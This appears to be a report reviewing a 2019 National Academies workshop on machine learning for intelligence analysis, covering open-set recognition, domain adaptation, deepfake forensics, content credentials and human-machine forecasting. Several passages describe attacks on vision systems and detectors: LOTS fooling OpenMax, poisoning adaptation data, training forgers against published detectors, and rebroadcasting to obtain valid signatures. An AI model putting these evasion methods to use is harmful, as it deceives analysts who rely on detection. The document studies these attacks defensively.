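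Open-set recognition has to limit both the risk of misclassifying known objects and the risk of giving a known label to something far from all training examples. Boult's OpenMax method replaces softmax. For each class, it averages the positions of correctly classified training examples in a late layer of the network and measures each example's distance from that average. It then fits a curve to the largest distances using extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. The curve gives the probability that a new input is too far away to belong to the class. OpenMax lowers the class's score based on this probability and adds the difference to an extra "unknown" class.

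The improvement was smaller than Boult had hoped. A network that has never learned to separate unknown objects from known ones may place them in the same region, so distance can't distinguish them. His team therefore changed the training, adding some examples of unknown objects and two new losses. One trains the network to spread its confidence evenly over all classes when it sees such an example. The other, called ObjectoSphere, builds on the tendency of unfamiliar inputs to produce shorter feature vectors. It pushes those vectors toward zero and keeps the vectors of known objects long. In face recognition this generally did better than the alternatives Boult compared it with. Whether it works on unforeseen objects depends on how much they resemble the unknowns used in training.

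OpenMax had also labeled some adversarial images as unknown, because their internal features did not fit the class that the network chose. Boult got around this with his own attack, layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS). It alters an image until its internal features match those of a chosen target, much like the first term in the poison frog calculation, so a test of distance in feature space does not flag the image. LOTS defeated OpenMax, which shows that a system that detects unfamiliar inputs can still be fooled by an attacker who imitates familiar ones. In one face recognition test with 12 attackers, LOTS matched the stored descriptions of other people more than 99 percent of the time. Training on LOTS images improved neither accuracy nor robustness.

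In the matrix, Boult asked for large, realistic open-set tests in the short term and for methods that work in high-dimensional feature spaces in the long term. The tests arrived on time, when Vaze and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed a larger set in 2021. They also found that a well-trained ordinary classifier could match specialized open-set methods if it used its raw scores, which suggests that better features may matter more than a special final step. Boult's forecast that LOTS attacks would carry over "reasonably" well to other systems is too vague to judge as right or wrong.

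### When the world differs from the training data

Models can also fail on classes they were trained on if the pictures look different from those in the training data. Hoffman noted that photographs from social media tend to have good lighting and composition, and that a model trained on sunny roads may not recognize roads covered in snow. Domain adaptation adjusts such a model using unlabeled pictures from the new setting.

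Hoffman's example was a network trained to read house numbers in Google Street View and then tested on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Without adaptation, it got 67 percent right. Her method, CyCADA, adapts the network without using the labels of the handwritten digits. It first redraws the street digits in the handwritten style. Earlier programs of this kind could turn a digit into a convincing image of a different one, so CyCADA requires the original classifier's output to be the same before and after the redrawing. It then trains a second classifier to identify which collection an image came from based on its features, and adjusts the features until that classifier fails. With CyCADA, accuracy rose to 90 percent.

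In domain adaptation theory, a classifier's error in the new setting is at most the sum of its error in the old setting, a measure of the distance between the two settings, and the error of the best single classifier for both. Adaptation reduces the distance, but nobody can check the last term without labels from the new setting. Intelligence agencies also face the risk that an adversary controls the place where the new pictures come from and poisons them.

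Hoogs described the same problem in Project Maven, the Defense Department's effort to deploy machine learning quickly. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning Systems* (2019), he said the project repeatedly found that commercial data, such as internet video, looks different from military surveillance video, so methods built for one did not transfer to the other.

Even one out-of-place object can make a detector fail. Tsotsos's team pasted an elephant into a picture of a living room, and a leading object detector failed to recognize it until they moved it slightly. He blamed interference between overlapping signals inside the network, and concluded that the architecture of deep learning has inherent failures that only a change of design can fix. The example shows that this detector depended on context and position, but not that every deep network must fail in this way. Living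 rooms with elephants are also rare in training data.

For the short term, Hoffman asked for effective measures of uncertainty, better automatic calibration and models that detect when conditions have changed. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence. ODNI's own research in TrojAI was still far from meeting these goals. Many of its detectors were sensitive to changes in how the testers had trained the models, such as the learning rate, and easily became too specialized for a single round. The evaluators also shifted toward a score that ignores calibration, to avoid penalizing detectors that ranked the models well but gave unreliable probabilities.

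## Forged images, machine forecasts and the human analyst

The National Academies' *Workshop Agenda* (2019) lists only two talks in the "Adversarial Attacks" session, by Matthew Turek and Hany Farid. Both were about forged images and video, not altered inputs or poisoned training data. A forgery is harder for a human reviewer to catch than an adversarial example such as Athalye's turtle, which a person still sees as a turtle. A good forgery deceives the analyst as well as the software, so Chellappa's advice to have an examiner work alongside the algorithm helps only if the examiner has some way to test the picture.

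### Three kinds of check

Turek managed MediFor, a media forensics program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Experts could already check images for manipulation by hand. In Turek's example, a manipulated image of a hovercraft landing, an examiner can compare the wakes, the shadows and the angle of the sun. But there were too few experts for the volume of material, and there was more software for making manipulations than for detecting them.

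MediFor automated three kinds of check. Digital checks look for inconsistencies in the pixels and the file, such as blurred edges around an inserted object, duplicated patches, or traces of two cameras. Physical checks look for violations of the laws of physics, such as shadows that point the wrong way or too many vanishing points. Semantic checks compare the picture with outside evidence. For example, other photographs of the same event may contradict the picture, or it may be an old one with a new date and place.

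The system then combined the results into a single integrity score and also reported on the individual indicators. Turek said that combining the results improved detection significantly. One reason is that the checks fail under different conditions. For example, heavy compression can destroy the digital traces of a forgery, but it does not remove a wrong shadow. Turek still found it challenging to determine how much confidence each check deserves and how to combine the scores.

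NIST ran the program's tests. Its test set grew from 13,500 images and 1,151 videos in 2017 to 151,200 images and 3,628 videos in 2018. Detectors did much worse on video, which Turek attributed to newer and less mature methods. Under the scoring rule for some of the results he presented, each detector could select which images to assess. This is a fair way to test a specialized tool, but the score doesn't measure how well the tool would do on the images it skipped.

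DARPA followed MediFor with Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), which began in 2020 and focused on errors of meaning, such as mismatched earrings on a synthetic face. It also tried to determine where a forgery came from and whether it was malicious. In March 2024, as the program neared its end, DARPA released a catalog of its tools and announced an open detection challenge. SemaFor directly pursued Turek's earlier request, in the capability matrix, for models that use context as well as data points.

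In his other entries, Turek asked for formal requirements for testing models, and these are still needed. In 2025 Nuria Chandra and colleagues published Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test set of forgeries that had circulated online in 2024. Leading open-source detectors scored 45 to 50 percent lower on it than on earlier test sets, by the main measure of how well a detector separates real from fake. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

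### Farid's three techniques

Farid's techniques each apply to a narrow set of videos, and he expected many such techniques together to cover a broad range. The first tests the path of anything that flies through the air unpowered, such as a man who slides off a ramp and lands in a pool. If wind and drag are negligible, he follows a parabola. His position along any direction in space then has the form a₀ + a₁t + a₂t², where t is time. A camera divides the sideways and vertical positions by the distance from the lens, so the horizontal position in the picture is

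x(t) = (a₀ + a₁t + a₂t²) / (c₀ + c₁t + c₂t²).

The vertical position has the same form and denominator. If the camera points straight at the plane of motion, the denominator is constant and the path in the picture is also a parabola. From other angles it generally isn't, which makes a forged path hard to spot by eye. The examiner marks the man's position in each frame, finds the values that fit best and checks whether the predicted path passes through the marks. Farid said the method can also handle a moving camera.

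The second technique uses shadows. His example was a video of an eagle that seems to snatch a small child from a park. An eagle's flight is too complicated to model, but the geometry of sunlight is simple. A point on an object, the matching point on its shadow and the sun all lie on one straight line. Straight lines stay straight in a photograph, so the lines an examiner draws for each object in a frame should all meet at one point, the position of the sun in the picture plane. This point often lies outside the frame. The lines for five objects in the park were consistent with one another, but those for the eagle and the child were not. Someone had made both on a computer and inserted them into real footage.

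The third technique detects deepfakes of well-known people. Farid showed a video in which former President Obama appears to say words spoken by the actor Jordan Peele. Only the mouth is fake, so the head and the rest of the face still move as they did when Obama was saying something else. Farid's team models how a particular person's expressions and head movements go with their speech, then checks whether a new video fits. In a 2019 paper, Shruti Agarwal, Farid and colleagues measured 20 facial and head movements in ten-second clips and calculated the correlation between every pair, which gave 190 numbers per clip. A program trained only on genuine clips of one person then flagged clips that did not fit that person's pattern. At the time of the workshop, the team was building models for individual world leaders and did not yet know whether the approach would work for other people.

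Farid acknowledged that forgers who understand these techniques can make more convincing fakes. An animator can calculate a correct parabola or place the shadows properly. Passing one of these tests is therefore much weaker evidence of authenticity than failing it is of forgery.

### Why 99 percent is not enough

Farid said that 99 percent accuracy is terrible, because one in every 100 fake videos would go undetected. False alarms can be an even bigger problem. For example, if a platform received a million videos, of which 1,000 were fake, a detector that was right 99 percent of the time on both kinds would miss 10 fakes and wrongly flag 9,990 real videos.

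| | Flagged as fake | Passed as real |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fake videos | 990 | 10 |
| 999,000 real videos | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The detector misses only 10 fakes, but just 990 (9 percent) of the 10,980 videos it flags are fake. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one real video in 1,000. Turek also said false alarms needed to come down.

The same detector is far more useful on material already under suspicion. If an analyst gives it 200 videos and half are fake, about 99 percent of its flags will be correct. An agency therefore needs to know both how accurate the detector is and how common forgeries are in the material it checks.

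### Signed pictures and secret code

Farid's main alternative to detection was a secure-imaging pipeline, which establishes where a picture came from. When the camera or app takes a picture, it computes a digital fingerprint of the image and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. If anyone later changes a pixel, the fingerprint no longer matches. Farid mentioned that the company Truepic had developed such a system. He also warned of the rebroadcast attack, in which a forger photographs a manipulated picture with a secure camera to get a valid signature for it.

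This proposal has fared well. In 2021 Truepic, Adobe, Microsoft and others founded a coalition that created the standard behind Content Credentials, which are signed records of a picture's origin and edits. Leica released the first camera with the feature in October 2023, just within the matrix's short term, and Google built it into its Pixel 10 phones in 2025. But the reliability of a signature depends on the device that makes it. In September 2025 a photographer found that a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure mode could produce a valid signature for a picture the camera had not taken, and Nikon revoked its certificates.

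Farid also wanted more cooperation from social media companies, which has come more slowly. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only one told users that it was not real. A missing credential is weak evidence of forgery, because most genuine pictures still don't have one. Intelligence agencies can ask their own staff and partners to sign pictures, but an adversary's footage will usually be unsigned.

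Farid said he had begun to question whether researchers should publish everything. A forger can use a published detector as the opponent in a GAN and train the generator until its fakes get past the detector. He suggested publishing the research but holding back the code. According to Casola and Ali, one participant replied that too much secrecy could leave the country unable to see what its adversaries are doing.

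Hoogs and Boult complained the next day that government programs were already too closed. Hoogs said journals and conferences often reject papers based on closed data because reviewers can't evaluate the methods, and Boult added that outsiders with better ideas never get to try them. An agency could address their complaint about data and still follow Farid's proposal about code by publishing its test sets and keeping its best detectors private, though attackers would learn something from the test sets.

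### Do people do better with a machine's forecast?

The workshop's statement of task included the question of how machine-made products could compare favorably with those of trained analysts. Aram Galstyan presented experimental results on forecasting. In his team's system, SAGE, which was part of an IARPA competition, volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a United Nations resolution on the Democratic Republic of Congo. Each forecast received a Brier score, the sum of (pₖ − oₖ)² over all outcomes k, where pₖ is the forecast probability and oₖ is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives 70 percent to the right answer scores 0.18, and one who gives 50 percent scores 0.5.

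In the first trial, some forecasters saw no machine output, some saw historical data, and some saw historical data and a machine forecast, which a standard statistical method had projected from past values. Forecasters with only the historical data did best. Galstyan explained that those who also saw a machine forecast moved toward it even when it was wrong.

A later analysis by his own team qualifies this account. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, treated each forecast as a mixture,

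y = αx + (1 − α)m,

where x is what the person would have forecast alone, m is the machine's forecast and α is the weight on the person's own view. They estimated x from people who had not seen the machine's forecast. The average α was 0.86, so forecasters mostly kept to their own opinion. The more skilled half gave the machine more weight than the others did, and were better at recognizing when it would help. Forecasters in general trusted it more when it agreed with them. The main problem was therefore that people trusted the machine at the wrong times, which a general warning against trusting machines would not fix. The method can't distinguish distrust of the machine from confidence in oneself, since both raise α.

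*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) gives the results of the team's larger trial, which ran from April to November 2019 with 398 questions. The scores in the table are adjusted for the difficulty of each question, and lower is better. The last column gives the cutoff score for the best quarter.

| What forecasters saw | Average score | Best quarter below |
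|---|---|---|
| No data or machine forecast (control group) | −0.021 | −0.486 |
| Historical data | 0.051 | −0.472 |
| Historical data and a machine forecast | 0.039 | −0.537 |
| The same, with adjustable models | 0.002 | −0.508 |

This time people who saw machine forecasts did slightly better than those who saw only data. But the control group did better on average than all the others, and the machine forecasts helped only skilled forecasters. The control group used a different website, which makes the comparison less certain.

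SAGE also combined the machine's forecasts with those of both its own forecasters and the control group. This combination scored 0.307, better than the 0.340 for the best combination from the control group alone. The result appears to support Galstyan, who had told the workshop that the best methods combine people and machines, although SAGE's combination also drew on about twice as many people. Benjamin and colleagues attributed about 31 percent of the advantage to better weighting of human forecasts, about 66 percent to adding SAGE's forecasters, and only 3 percent to adding the machine forecasts directly. The machine also had an indirect influence, because some of SAGE's forecasters had seen its predictions.

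Machine forecasts helped more when there were fewer human forecasters. When the researchers randomly removed human forecasters, accuracy fell less if the combined forecast included machine forecasts. An agency with too many questions for its staff might benefit more from this help than from a small improvement on questions many people already study.

Chellappa cited stronger evidence for human-machine teamwork, from research on face recognition. A 2018 study by Jonathon Phillips and colleagues, including Chellappa, asked people and algorithms to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The best algorithm performed about as well as trained forensic examiners. Combining its judgments with one examiner's was more accurate than combining two examiners' judgments. The study used only 20 pairs of faces, but it compared machines with professionals. SAGE's 2019 forecasters came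 from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so SAGE's results don't show how the system would compare with intelligence analysts.

### Machine forecasters since then

SAGE's machine forecasts came mostly from simple statistical methods, which needed a suitable series of past values. Systems built on language models can now search for news and reason about events without such a history. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events.

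Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 while the AI systems kept improving. The institute had acknowledged this limitation and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

Contests in which people and machines forecast at the same time avoid the problem. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. They had led by 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals still took the top four individual places. An AI won another contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human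 forecasters* (2026).

The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), though he now works with an AI forecasting company. The evidence supports rough equality between the models and top forecasters on ordinary questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander cautioned that nobody yet knows how well this carries over to other kinds of questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. Analysts often have to answer such conditional questions when they advise on a decision.

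Galstyan's only entry in the matrix was "hybrid sensemaking systems", meaning analysts who work with several models to understand a situation. The entry is too broad to score, and the recent contests don't help because they compare people with machines. They don't measure whether a person improves the forecast of a machine that is already as good as the person.

### Tools that analysts can shape

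Three other speakers wanted to give people more insight into models or control over them. Anna Rohrbach's team found that people could better predict whether a model would be right when it explained its answer. But when the team attacked a model that answers questions about pictures, the model focused on parts of the picture that seemed to justify the wrong answer, so this kind of explanation could increase misplaced trust.

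Yunyao Li described tools that let an expert highlight examples in a document, then accept, reject or refine the rules the software suggests. For the long term, she wanted explainable models that adapt easily to new languages and subjects with little labeled data. Language models have largely achieved this adaptability, but an expert can't read and edit their parameters like a list of rules. Two of her short-term entries, SystemT and SystemER, were already IBM products.

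Hoogs's software lets marine biologists build their own classifiers without any knowledge of deep learning. According to the National Academies, a user picks a picture of a fish, the program finds similar ones, and the user marks which are correct until the results are good enough. Hoogs said a nearly identical system for satellite images could search for things nobody had built a model for, such as surface-to-air missile sites. He warned that users introduce biases when they choose the examples, so they need to understand validation.

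Several of Hoogs's forecasts for video have come true, though not always in the way he expected. His short-term list included searches in ordinary language and GANs that work well on video. Such searches became practical for images in 2021 with OpenAI's CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. Convincing synthetic video also arrived, but mainly through diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. OpenAI previewed its Sora video generator in February 2024, two months after the short term ended. The deadline for Hoogs's long-term goal, human-level accuracy in recognizing complex activities in surveillance video, is December 2028.
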